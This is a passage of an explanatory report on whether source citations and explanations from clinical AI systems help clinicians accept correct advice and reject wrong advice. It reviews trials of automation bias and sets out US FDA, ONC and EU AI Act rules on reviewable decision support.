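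The paper reports that CHECK reduced hallucinations from 31% to 0.3%, but the comparison favors CHECK. The model hallucinated in 31% of answers when it had only a trial's title, and in 0.3% when it had a prepared summary. With the full registry record, which is closer to ordinary retrieval, the rate was 3.6%, and another 16% of answers were coverage gaps. The model also judged its own answers.

### What remains for the clinician

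After these automatic checks, the anaesthesiologist still has to decide whether the information about the patient is currently true, whether the advice leaves out anything important, and whether its benefits outweigh its risks in this case. She may also need to read the quote herself, because the checkers miss many errors.

Clinicians often check answers less formally. *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care* reports that doctors in the United States and the Netherlands relied on their own knowledge and gut feeling, asked the model further questions, or checked how reliable its sources were. Gut feeling can help a doctor notice a strange answer, but not that a familiar claim cites the wrong paper. Checking a source's reputation won't reveal this either, because an article in a respected journal may not support the claim.

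Thorough checking takes far longer than the anaesthesiologist has:

- In the VeriFact study, 25 clinicians spent 1,618 hours on the 13,290 statements. With three clinicians for each statement, that comes to about 2.4 minutes per judgement. At that speed, an answer with seven claims would take one person about 17 minutes.
- In *Using Large Language Models to Address Contextual Questions in Systematic Reviews*, researchers needed 10 to 30 minutes to evaluate and fact-check the AI's answers for each review in one dataset, and 15 to 60 minutes in another.

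None of these studies took place at the bedside. Reading a short quote beside a claim should be much quicker than searching a patient's record, but the studies did not time clinicians doing it. Atomic fact-checking is automatic, but it uses about ten times as many tokens as writing the answer, which makes the system slower and more expensive.

For alerts during surgery, the hospital should do most of the checking in advance. A guideline's wording doesn't change between patients, so a pharmacist or librarian could check the recommendation once, save the supporting passage and review it when a new edition appears. The alert would have to use that approved text, because a language model could introduce an error each time it wrote a new explanation. The anaesthesiologist could then spend the short time she has on the sensor, the bleeding and the patient.

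## Whether explanations help clinicians accept good advice and reject bad

An accurate, well-sourced explanation can still lead to worse decisions. Even if a pharmacist has checked every word of the note beside the vasopressor alert, the anaesthesiologist may find it just as persuasive when the sensor is misplaced as when the patient's pressure is about to fall. To learn whether an explanation helps, researchers have to examine separately how clinicians respond to correct advice and to wrong advice.

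### Counting right decisions

A simple calculation needs three numbers:

- *p* is the share of the system's advice that is correct.
- *a* is the share of correct advice that clinicians accept.
- *o* is the share of wrong advice that clinicians accept, so it measures over-reliance.

Suppose that rejecting wrong advice always gives a right decision and rejecting correct advice always gives a wrong one. Then

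$$\text{share of right decisions} = ap + (1-o)(1-p)$$

In an invented case, clinicians who see only the advice accept 75% of it when it is correct and 40% when it is wrong. With an explanation, they accept 95% of the correct advice and 70% of the wrong advice.

| Share of advice that is correct | Right decisions without the explanation | Right decisions with it |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 72% | 82% |
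| 60% | 69% | 69% |
| 50% | 67.5% | 62.5% |

The explanation has the same effect on the clinicians in every row, yet it helps in the top row and does harm in the bottom one. It breaks even when the correct advice it gets people to accept exactly balances the wrong advice. If Δ*a* and Δ*o* are the increases in *a* and *o*, this happens at

$$p = \frac{\Delta o}{\Delta a + \Delta o} = \frac{0.30}{0.20 + 0.30} = 0.6$$

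Even in the top row, the clinicians did not become better at judging the advice. The explanation narrowed the gap between their acceptance rates for correct and wrong advice from 35 percentage points to 25. They made more right decisions because they accepted more advice of both kinds and most of it was correct, so simply telling them to trust the system might have worked as well.

The formula also treats both mistakes as equally harmful. If accepting wrong advice did three times as much harm as rejecting correct advice, the break-even point would rise from 60% to about 82%, and the explanation in the top row would do slightly more harm than good. For the hip patient, an unnecessary vasopressor and several minutes of low blood pressure are unlikely to be equally harmful.

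The value of *p* also varies between groups of patients. A system that is right 80% of the time overall might be right only half the time for elderly patients with kidney disease. An explanation that helps most patients could then harm that group.

### How strongly wrong advice sways clinicians

Wrong advice can mislead even very experienced clinicians. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious mammograms looked. They saw suggested ratings from a simulated system that they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

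When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists. It still fell among the very experienced ones, but by less, from 82% to 46%.

Training does not seem to keep clinicians from accepting bad advice either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All of them had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Half received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

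Physicians offered unaltered advice averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning across all six cases, and those offered flawed advice averaged 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. Only three of the cases contained errors, so the effect on those was probably larger. If both groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the group offered flawed advice scored about 62% on the three with errors. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so some physicians may never have seen the errors.

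The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice. It also didn't compare different explanations.

### Explanations next to wrong advice

Jabbour and colleagues' 2023 JAMA paper, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether an explanation helps clinicians notice a bad model. In the study, 457 hospital clinicians diagnosed patients with acute breathing failure from written cases with chest X-rays. Some of the AI models were deliberately biased, such as one inclined to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. About half the clinicians also saw heatmaps showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model.

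A biased model lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points from a baseline of 73%. With heatmaps, accuracy fell by 9.1 points, but the smaller drop could easily be due to chance. The heatmaps contained clues that something was wrong, but most clinicians evidently did not use them to reject the advice.

A misleading explanation can also do harm of its own. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 111 medical students. Misleading explanations made the students' diagnoses less accurate, while correct explanations did not significantly improve accuracy compared with no explanation. The participants were novices, so qualified clinicians may react differently. If they react the same way, even a very small number of misleading explanations in a hospital would do more harm than the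 correct ones do good.

### Bare diagnoses, lists and step-by-step reasoning

The form of an explanation may matter as well as its accuracy. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, making 2,020 assessments. Each case had a short description and at least one CT or MRI image, and the radiologists wrote their diagnosis in their own words. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4:

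- a single diagnosis with little or no explanation;
- a list of the five most likely diagnoses, with a short justification for each;
- a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

The next table shows how often GPT-4 was right, how much better the radiologists did than those working alone, and how often their diagnosis matched GPT-4's. The ranges separate cases where the explanation itself was correct from cases where it was not.

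| Advice | GPT-4's accuracy | Radiologists' gain | Match when GPT-4 was right | Match when GPT-4 was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five (first choice) | 65% | 2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

Only the gain with step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues think the reasoning helped radiologists spot and correct GPT-4's errors, but the last column gives this little support. Radiologists who saw the reasoning gave the same wrong diagnosis as GPT-4 in 30% of cases, about as often as those who saw only a diagnosis.

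Part of the advantage must come from the advice itself, because GPT-4 was right in one more case out of 20 when it reasoned step by step. To remove this difference, the researchers looked only at cases in which all three versions were right or all three were wrong. In those cases, the radiologists scored 90% with a single diagnosis, 96% with the list and 94% with the reasoning, compared with 78% alone. The reasoning no longer had a significant effect. Spitzer and colleagues object that this analysis leaves out the cases where the kind of advice made the most difference. A separate analysis of all the cases, adjusted for GPT-4's correctness, still favoured the reasoning. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether reading the reasoning helped.

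The matches are also an imperfect measure of acceptance. The radiologists did not record a diagnosis before seeing the advice, so some would have given GPT-4's answer anyway.

The results for the list are more worrying, because when GPT-4's first choice was wrong, most radiologists given a list chose it too. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five options looks complete, so people stop looking for others. A doctor in Bristol had the same concern about lists of three. Yet the radiologists rated all three kinds of advice about equally helpful, so a hospital that asked only for their opinions would have missed the problem.

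### When the advice comes with sources

The most detailed evidence on citations comes from *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, by Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026). They built CORA, a retrieval-augmented system that answers questions about skin disease and shows the guideline or textbook passages it used. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, making 736 decisions. For each question, they first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer and sources, rated whether each source supported that answer, and finally kept or changed their own answer.

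Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The paper gives enough counts to work out what happened when CORA was right and when it was wrong.

| | CORA right | CORA wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 644 | 92 |
| Physician right before seeing CORA's answer | 473 (73%) | 48 (52%) |
| Physician right afterwards | 577 (90%) | 31 (34%) |

CORA's advice raised physicians' accuracy by 16 percentage points when the advice was right and lowered it by 18 points when the advice was wrong. If physicians always responded this way, CORA would improve their accuracy overall as long as it was right more than about 53% of the time. It was right in 87.5% of these decisions, and physicians would have done better by copying every answer than they did by using their own judgement.

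But the researchers used only the questions for which the software rated the evidence it had found as sufficient, which were fewer than half of the original collection. CORA would probably have been wrong more often on the others.

The table also shows a limit of the simple formula. In 44 of the 92 decisions where CORA was wrong, the physician had also started with a wrong answer, and none of those 44 decisions ended with the right one. Rejecting wrong advice is enough when the only choice is whether to give a drug, but with four or five possible diagnoses, the clinician still has to find the right one.

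#### What a supportive citation did

The physicians' ratings of the sources are the most interesting part of the study. The next table covers only the cases in which either the physician or CORA, but not both, was right at first.

| | At least one citation seemed supportive | No citation seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Switched from a wrong answer to CORA's right one | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
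| Abandoned a right answer when CORA was wrong | 15 of 23 (65%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

Physicians changed their minds almost as readily for wrong advice as for correct advice when a citation seemed to support it. Chanda and colleagues see this as a serious safety risk. They argue that a citation that is on topic but doesn't establish the answer may be more dangerous than no citation, because it makes a wrong answer look verifiable.

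That is a real danger, but switching to CORA's answer was usually correct when a citation seemed supportive. In those disagreements, CORA was right 121 times and the physician 23 times. Even when no citation seemed supportive, CORA was right twice as often as the physician, yet the physicians dismissed most of its correct answers. Overall, they missed 61 chances to correct a mistake and gave up a right answer for CORA's wrong one 17 times. In this study, they lost more right answers through under-reliance than through over-reliance, although some of the 17 might have been worse for a real patient than the missed corrections.

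It is also unclear whether the citations caused the switches. The physicians rated the sources after seeing CORA's answer, and a physician who already suspected that CORA was right may have read the passages more generously. The researchers told them to judge the support separately from the answer, but people can't always do that. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that they did not vary the citations experimentally. The 65% figure also comes from just 23 decisions, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 47% to 83%.

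Chanda and colleagues go too far in claiming that no source could truly have supported a wrong answer. A guideline passage may recommend a drug as the first choice for a disease, and so support an answer naming that drug, but the answer would still be wrong if the patient in the question was pregnant and could not take it. A clinician who correctly checked that the passage supported the answer, but not whether it applied to the patient, would still accept bad advice.

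No group saw CORA's answers without the sources, so we can't tell how much the citations contributed to the overall gain. The test of Prescience, which predicts low blood oxygen during surgery, also lacked this kind of comparison. Some physicians may also have improved just because they looked at the question a second time.

### Trials of trust

Other trials have measured how much clinicians trust advice with linked sources. *Atomic Fact-Checking Increases Clinician Trust in Large Language Model Recommendations* (Adams, Marx and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these, a randomised trial of cancer treatment recommendations with 356 clinicians. Some of the clinicians saw each recommendation broken into small claims with links to guideline documents.

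The share of clinicians who expressed trust rose from 26.9% to 66.5%. The standardised effect (the difference between group averages divided by the spread of the ratings) was 0.94, compared with 0.25 to 0.50 for more traditional explanations. The clinicians gave 7,476 ratings, an average of 21 each, so the increase in trust is unlikely to be due to chance.

In the trial's abstract, Adams and colleagues do not mention whether any of the recommendations were wrong, and they give no separate ratings for right and wrong ones. This matters more than the size of the effect, because if all the recommendations were correct, the trial can show that fact-checking reduces distrust of good advice but not whether it helps clinicians reject bad advice. If some were wrong, the researchers would need to show that trust in those fell, or rose less than trust in the correct ones.

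Suppose acceptance rose by the same 40 percentage points for right and wrong recommendations. The break-even point would then be 50%, so clinicians would make more right decisions with any system that was right more than half the time. But they would also accept many more of the system's mistakes, and would be no better at recognising them.

*Enhancing clinicians’ trust in large language models via transparent source attribution* (Carl, Hetz and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller trial in which thirty urologists compared UroBot with ChatGPT on ten cases. UroBot, a chatbot the team developed, answers questions about cancers of the urinary tract and related organs, with references in the text and a preview of each source.

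| | UroBot | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations | 73% | 50% |
| Source attribution | 74% | 30% |
| Sources the urologists could verify | 84% | 35% |

The urologists also trusted UroBot more, but the trial can't show that the sources were the reason. UroBot gave better answers, and people should trust a system more when it is right more often. Isolating the effect of the sources would have required showing the same answers with and without them. The urologists were judging the chatbots' answers, so we can't tell from the results how many of UroBot's wrong recommendations they would have followed.

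People can come to trust an answer more without checking it. Chanda and colleagues cite a study in which even randomly chosen citations increased non-experts' trust in a language model's answers.

### What the reviews found

Explanations don't consistently improve clinicians' performance with AI. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* covers 45 studies with at least 30 participants each, 13 of which measured the effect of explanations on performance. Performance improved in five, got worse in two and did not change in six, including the study by Jabbour and colleagues.

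The mixed results make more sense if we separate correct advice from wrong advice. In two studies, explanations led clinicians to accept more correct advice. In three studies, including one of those two, explanations made performance worse when the AI was wrong. But in two studies, clinicians trusted the AI less after seeing it explain wrong advice, which is what a good explanation should achieve. A study's overall result may therefore depend heavily on how many of the AI's answers were wrong, as in the invented case.

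The findings on experience are also mixed. In one study, when the AI was uncertain, explanations helped experts but not non-experts, perhaps because recognizing a flawed reason takes some knowledge. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) describes a different result, in which marked-up X-rays made emergency and internal medicine physicians more accurate but did not clearly help radiologists. Non-specialists may benefit from seeing where to look but be unable to tell when a mark is in the wrong place.

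*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a larger review by Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), covered 140 studies, of which 121 reported favourable results. "Favourable" could mean more accurate diagnoses, faster work or simply that users liked the system, and Strong and colleagues warn against reading the figure as an estimate of how well AI works. Of the 57 studies that measured trust, 41 asked people how much they trusted the system, and only six checked whether their trust matched the system's correctness.

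Explanations and displays of uncertainty appeared in 53 of the 140 studies. In 38 of these, some form of explanation made the AI easier to interpret or improved accuracy. In 22, some format increased mental effort or encouraged over-reliance. The two groups overlap because a study could find that one format helped and another caused problems.

Most of this research was done in conditions unlike those of an operating room. Of the 45 studies in the smaller review, 29 used images or video and only two took place in real clinical settings. A radiologist can look at a still image again, but during surgery a patient's blood pressure may change before the anaesthesiologist has finished reading the explanation.

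### Whether clinicians open the sources

A citation can help a clinician catch an error only if she reads the source. These trials provide no good estimate of how often clinicians read sources when doing so is optional. Chanda and colleagues required participants to rate every source before continuing, and highlighted the relevant sentences for them. Neither Adams and colleagues nor Carl and colleagues report in their abstracts how often clinicians opened a source.

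The closest evidence suggests that many clinicians would not read explanations properly. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a study by Naiseh and colleagues in which physicians and pharmacists working in cancer care often made decisions without doing so. Some weren't interested, some didn't want the delay, and others found the explanations repetitive, too complex or irrelevant to the case. Some of those who did read them were looking for confirmation of what they already thought. The low use of infobuttons also suggests limited interest in explanations, although many users may have had no question to look up.

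In a follow-up study, 41 practitioners were more inclined to accept recommendations that came with explanations, but the explanations did not help them identify wrong recommendations. So a source could increase *o* even if no one opens it, because its presence is reassuring.

Naiseh and colleagues propose adding some friction, such as asking clinicians to confirm a decision or showing them an alternative that challenges their usual habits. Chanda and colleagues suggest that a system could require an explicit check before a clinician changes an answer, and indicate whether a source proves the answer or only deals with the same subject. These ideas are worth testing, but the extra step has to be short because the anaesthesiologist has about a minute for the whole decision. Chanda and colleagues expected each question in their study to take longer, between 75 seconds and two minutes including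 all the ratings, in a session of 20 to 30 minutes.

Software can easily record how often clinicians open sources, but the record would be more useful if it also showed whether the advice turned out to be right. Clinicians who open one source in 20 may be checking sensibly if they choose the doubtful cases, but poorly if they open sources only when the advice surprises them.

### Validation or explanation

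Some researchers think hospitals should rely on testing AI models thoroughly rather than on explaining individual predictions. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam made an influential case for this in their 2021 paper *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*. They point out that a heatmap on a chest X-ray shows which area was important to the model's prediction, but not what in that area mattered. If the map highlights part of a lung, the model may have responded to a sign of pneumonia, the outline of the heart or a quirk of the X-ray machine. The clinician has to guess which, and people tend to assume that the model used the feature they would have used.

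Ghassemi and colleagues conclude that current explanation methods can't reassure a clinician that a particular decision is right. They recommend carefully validating the model instead, by testing how well it performs, including on patients from other hospitals. They still think explanations can help developers find faults in a model. The trial by Jabbour and colleagues later supported their scepticism, since heatmaps did not keep clinicians from being misled by biased models.

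In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), a study of how clinicians respond to AI treatment recommendations, participants said they would trust the system more readily once there was plenty of credible evidence for it. They most often suggested a randomised trial of whether its advice improved patient care.

One reply is that validation measures average performance, while the clinician has to treat an individual, such as Alice, the cancer patient who hoped to see her granddaughter's birth. An excellent validation record also would not reveal the badly placed sensor in the hip case. Clinicians therefore need information about the individual case, but it does not follow that a heatmap or a SHAP chart provides it.

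A different reply is that clinicians may understand validation evidence no better than they understand explanations. *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management* (2024) studied how 32 participants combined results from randomised trials with a model's predictions when choosing a treatment. When the two disagreed, most participants shifted towards the treatment favoured by the model before learning anything about the model's quality. They later saw the results of a replication procedure and adjusted their confidence accordingly, but 20 of the 32 could not correctly describe the procedure. Those 20 reacted appropriately to evidence they did not understand, which might not protect them from a poor validation study.

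The argument about heatmaps also doesn't apply directly to guideline passages and research findings. Ghassemi and colleagues mainly criticise attempts to explain why the model produced its output, whereas a guideline passage helps a clinician judge whether the output is right. She can compare the recommendation with the patient without having to guess what the model saw. The CORA study suggests that such passages have a related weakness, since people may see more support in them than is there. Better checking and clearer statements of applicability could reduce this problem.

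The formula shows why a hospital that wants explanations still needs to validate the model. Validation estimates *p*, and without *p* the hospital can't tell whether an explanation that increases both *a* and *o* will do more good than harm. Testing the model alone doesn't measure *a* or *o*, so researchers also have to test clinicians using the model, including when its advice is wrong.

To test the vasopressor alert, researchers could replay recorded operations to anaesthesiologists, as Lundberg and colleagues did with Prescience. They could randomly assign each anaesthesiologist to see the ordinary data, the alert alone or the alert with its explanation. Some alerts would have to be false, including a few caused by a badly placed sensor. To estimate *o* to within 10 percentage points, researchers might need about 100 decisions on false alerts in each group that saw alerts, about twice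 the 48 decisions that the CORA study used to calculate how often clinicians resisted wrong advice.

If only one alert in five is false, each of those groups needs about 500 decisions. The researchers could save time by adding more false alerts, but participants who notice many mistakes may become warier than they would be at work, which would make the estimate of *o* too low.

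## What the law requires clinicians to be able to review

Regulators tend to ask whether developers have given clinicians enough information to judge the software's advice. They rarely require developers to show that clinicians reject wrong advice. In the United States, whether clinicians have this information helps determine which software is not regulated as a medical device. In the European Union, developers of high-risk systems will have to provide it, but for most medical software this duty will not apply until August 2028.

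### Four conditions in American law

In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress removed some decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices, sets out its reading of the law in guidance. The current version is the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January to replace one from 6 January. To escape regulation, software must meet all four of these conditions:

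1. It is not meant to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment that takes measurements from the body.
2. It is meant to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's test results, published studies or guidelines.
3. It is meant to support or provide recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
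4. It is meant to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on those recommendations when deciding about an individual patient.

Independent review is therefore a condition for an exemption, and clinicians have no general right to such review. Hospitals can still use software that fails a condition, but the FDA regulates it as a device, and the manufacturer may need the agency's clearance or approval before selling it. The guidance is not binding, so a developer can meet the fourth condition in a way the guidance doesn't describe.

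### What a developer should show

For the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that developers provide:

- the software's purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for;
- the inputs it needs, how staff should obtain them and how good the data must be;
- a plain description of how the developer built and tested the algorithm, including whose data it used and how well it performed in clinical studies;
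- relevant information about the patient, including any missing, corrupted or unexpected inputs.

Most of this concerns the model in general and could go in a manual, but the last item has to change with each patient. The FDA adds that clinicians will understand a recommendation better if they can see how the software applied its logic to the patient, for example by matching the patient's data to guideline criteria.

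One of the FDA's examples is software that ranks cancer drugs using a database of clinical studies. The developer explains how it chose the studies, identifies the full reports, and summarises the strength of each study, including the number of patients and whether researchers assigned treatments at random. The software also shows which studies most closely match the patient. This resembles the note about the blood pressure trial that the anaesthesiologist could read before the hip operation, except that the FDA does not explicitly ask for mismatches between the studies and the patient.

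In another example, software suggests follow-up for people with chronic lung disease based on their age and how far they walk each day. It compares the patient with similar people and warns of days with no step count. A suggestion does not need support from a published study. The FDA expects developers to identify their sources, with a date or version for guidelines, but those sources can include information the developer supplies.

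The guidance also does not require SHAP or any other feature attribution. A developer could meet the fourth condition by showing that the patient clearly matches a guideline, which helps the clinician judge whether the advice is right.

### Changes since 2022

Under the FDA's previous guidance, from 2022, software for urgent decisions was less likely to meet the third condition. According to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022), the agency thought that such software, like highly automated software, was more likely to replace a professional's judgement than to support it.

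Critics objected that Congress had set no such limit. King & Spalding's *FDA's Final Clinical Decision Support Guidance*, a law firm's note to clients, argued that the FDA had added conditions that are not in the statute. The chairman of the Senate health committee also criticized the guidance, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

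The FDA formally defended its 2022 position in January 2025, then removed urgency from the third condition a year later (National Law Review, 2026). It made the change without asking for public comment, which Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call unusual for a revision of this size.

This makes little difference to urgent software, because the FDA now excludes it under the fourth condition. The FDA reasons that a professional facing a critical, time-sensitive decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice. This argument fits more naturally under the fourth condition, since professionals need time to carry out a review. But Congress did not mention time there either, so critics can still object.

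The advice on what to show has changed less. In 2022, the FDA asked for a summary of the logic or methods behind the recommendations. It now asks for a summary of the general approach, which could include the logic or methods, in as much detail as suits the users and their working conditions. It also recommends putting the information that matters most for the decision first and making more detail available, much like the two-level ventilator screen.

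In a larger change, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules for software that recommends a single option if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets every condition except the third. The FDA still considers that a specific treatment output or directive fails that condition.

### The hip-fracture alert

The vasopressor alert fails under both versions of the guidance. The table applies the current version, and its judgements are inferences about the invented case.

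| Condition | The alert | Would a better explanation change this? |
|---|---|---|
| No images, signals or patterns | Fails, because it analyses continuous readings from the arterial line | No |
| Medical information | Meets it only in part, since age and kidney disease count but the stream of readings does not | No |
| Recommendations that support the professional | Probably fails, because it names one treatment when fluid, less anaesthetic or waiting may also be reasonable | No, although a list of options might |
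| Independent review | Fails, because the anaesthesiologist has about a minute | No |

The FDA gives a similar example. Software that estimates the risk of death in the months after a lung transplant can avoid the device rules if it is used for planning. Software remains a device if it predicts death during an operation from near real-time measurements to guide an immediate response, or if it predicts a heart attack or similar event within 24 hours. The hip alert predicts only ten minutes ahead.

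The FDA treats a single blood pressure result as medical information and repeated measurements as a pattern, though it acknowledges a continuum between the two. If the developer used arm-cuff readings taken every few minutes and the software analysed the trend, the readings would probably still count as a pattern and the software would not meet the first condition. Even if the readings did not count as a pattern, the alert would fail the fourth condition because it is urgent.

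Under the 2022 guidance, the alert's urgency and its single recommendation would both have counted against it on the third condition. Its use of continuous readings ruled it out under either year's guidance.

Software that advises on the patient's ACE inhibitor the evening before surgery could be exempt, because it could work from the medical record, list the options with the relevant guidelines and trials, and leave the anaesthesiologist time to read them. The FDA's examples of exempt software include matching a patient's information to guidelines or to peer-reviewed studies. Advice about the same patient the next morning could still be regulated.

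### Information about tools in health records

A separate federal rule, HTI-1, covers software for electronic health records. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) published it in January 2024 (ONC, 2024). ONC runs a certification programme for such software and dropped infobuttons from its requirements.

Under HTI-1, developers of certified record software must give users facts about decision support tools, called source attributes. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists many of them, including the tool's developer, funding source, output, purpose, out-of-scope uses, and training and testing data. Users must be able to find a plain-language description on the screen or through a link. People often call this a "model card" requirement.

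These facts could answer some of the questions that Dutch clinicians asked about the patients whose data were used to build a model. But they are the same for every patient, so a clinician could read them all without learning why the model gave a particular patient a score of 0.7, or whether one of the readings was false. The list includes a bibliographic citation, a requirement carried over from older rules for decision support based on published evidence. The citation identifies the source of the tool's rule, but developers do not have to find studies that fit each patient.

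HTI-1 applies only to predictive tools that a developer supplies as part of certified record software, as Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains. The rule would not cover the vasopressor alert if a monitor manufacturer sold the alert separately.

#### The proposal to remove the requirement

On 29 December 2025 the office, now called ASTP/ONC, published a proposed rule, HTI-5, that would remove the model card requirement completely. Comments closed on 27 February 2026. ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* still described HTI-5 as a proposed rule in late August 2026, and no final rule is known as of early October, so the requirement appears to remain in force. According to Holland & Knight (2026), the removal would take effect on the day the office publishes a final rule. Drummond Group's *How the HTI-5 Proposed Rule Affects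 ASTP/ONC Certification* advises developers not to remove anything before then.

Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* says the proposal was made partly because nobody has shown that model cards are clinically useful. That may be true, but the requirement had applied for less than a year when the office proposed removing it, which left little time to collect evidence. A hospital also needs some of the information in model cards before it buys a tool, whether or not anyone reads it at the bedside. Mondaq's *HHS Proposes Rule to Deregulate Health IT* describes the requirements as among the only federal transparency safeguards for AI in health care.

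### The European AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts duties on providers, who develop an AI system or sell it under their own name, and on deployers, who use it. In the hip case, the hospital is the deployer. Three articles of the Act deal with explanation.

Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Providers must supply instructions that cover, among other things, the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and human oversight measures. Where appropriate, the instructions must also cover performance in particular groups of people. If the system can produce information that helps explain its output, the instructions must describe that ability, but this wording does not require an explanation for every patient.

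Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. Unlike the American exemption, Article 14 does not exclude urgent decisions, so it will apply to the vasopressor alert too.

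Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on a high-risk system's output and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. This is closer to the physician's duty to explain a treatment to Alice, the cancer patient, than to a feature attribution. But the right covers only uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include emergency patient triage and deciding who is eligible for public health care services. Annex III does not include most software that recommends treatment, so the hip patient would have no right to an explanation under Article 86.

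#### When the rules apply

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026 and August 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them but did not change the wording of these three articles. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the amended Act with the changes marked.

| Software | Articles 13 and 14 apply from | Covered by Article 86? |
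|---|---|---|
| Medical device software that needs an outside assessment, such as the vasopressor alert | 2 August 2028 | No, unless Annex III also lists its use |
| Emergency patient triage and other uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027 | Yes |

So neither Article 13 nor Article 14 will apply to the alert in December 2026, but the alert will still have to meet existing device law's requirements for safety and instructions.

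The high-risk rules will apply to a system put on the market before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. Until then, the provider can keep selling new units of the same model without complying. A hospital could therefore buy a blood pressure system in 2029 that has never had to comply with Article 13, as long as the first unit went on sale before August 2028 and the design has not changed. Systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline of 2 August 2030, which may matter for some public hospitals. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* warns that the regulation leaves unclear how large a design change has to be to trigger the rules.

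The status of Article 86 is less clear. The Omnibus did not postpone it, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the exception for older systems covers the whole Act except its prohibitions. On a plain reading, if a hospital uses an older system to triage a patient in December 2026, the patient probably can't yet enforce a right to an explanation.

Before the duties take effect, they could also become lighter for medical devices. The Omnibus allows the European Commission to limit Articles 13 and 14, among others, where device law already gives equivalent protection, and requires it to specify those cases by 2 August 2027. Taylor Wessing's *AI-Enabled Medical Devices and IVDs Confirmed as High-Risk* (2026) describes a separate proposal from December 2025 that would make device law the main framework for medical AI.

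### Reasons for this patient, and references

A developer could comply with several of these rules without giving a reason specific to the patient or citing a single study.

| Rule | Information about the model in general | Basis of one recommendation | Literature references |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA's fourth condition | Yes | Yes, including missing or unexpected data | Yes, if the advice relies on published sources |
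| HTI-1 | Yes | No | Only for the source of an evidence-based tool |
| Article 13 | Yes | Only what users need to interpret the output | No |
| Article 14 | Yes, especially the system's limits | A way to interpret and override the output, but not necessarily written reasons | No |
| Article 86 | No | Yes, for the affected person who asks | No |

The FDA's fourth condition comes closest to requiring a context-aware explanation, but it matters only for software that can qualify for the exemption. The vasopressor alert is a device whether or not it shows its reasons, so its developer gains nothing under that condition by showing them. The FDA may look at what the alert displays when reviewing it, but the guidance doesn't cover what regulated devices must show.

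### Review when there is little time

Requiring advice to be reviewable can help even when the clinician has only a minute to review it. The requirement forces the developer to decide which patients the software is for, which inputs it needs and what should happen when one is missing. Some of the resulting information, such as a warning about an unusual pressure reading, takes seconds to read, and the anaesthesiologist could study the rest before the operation. If something goes wrong, the hospital can use the recorded inputs and reasons to find out why.

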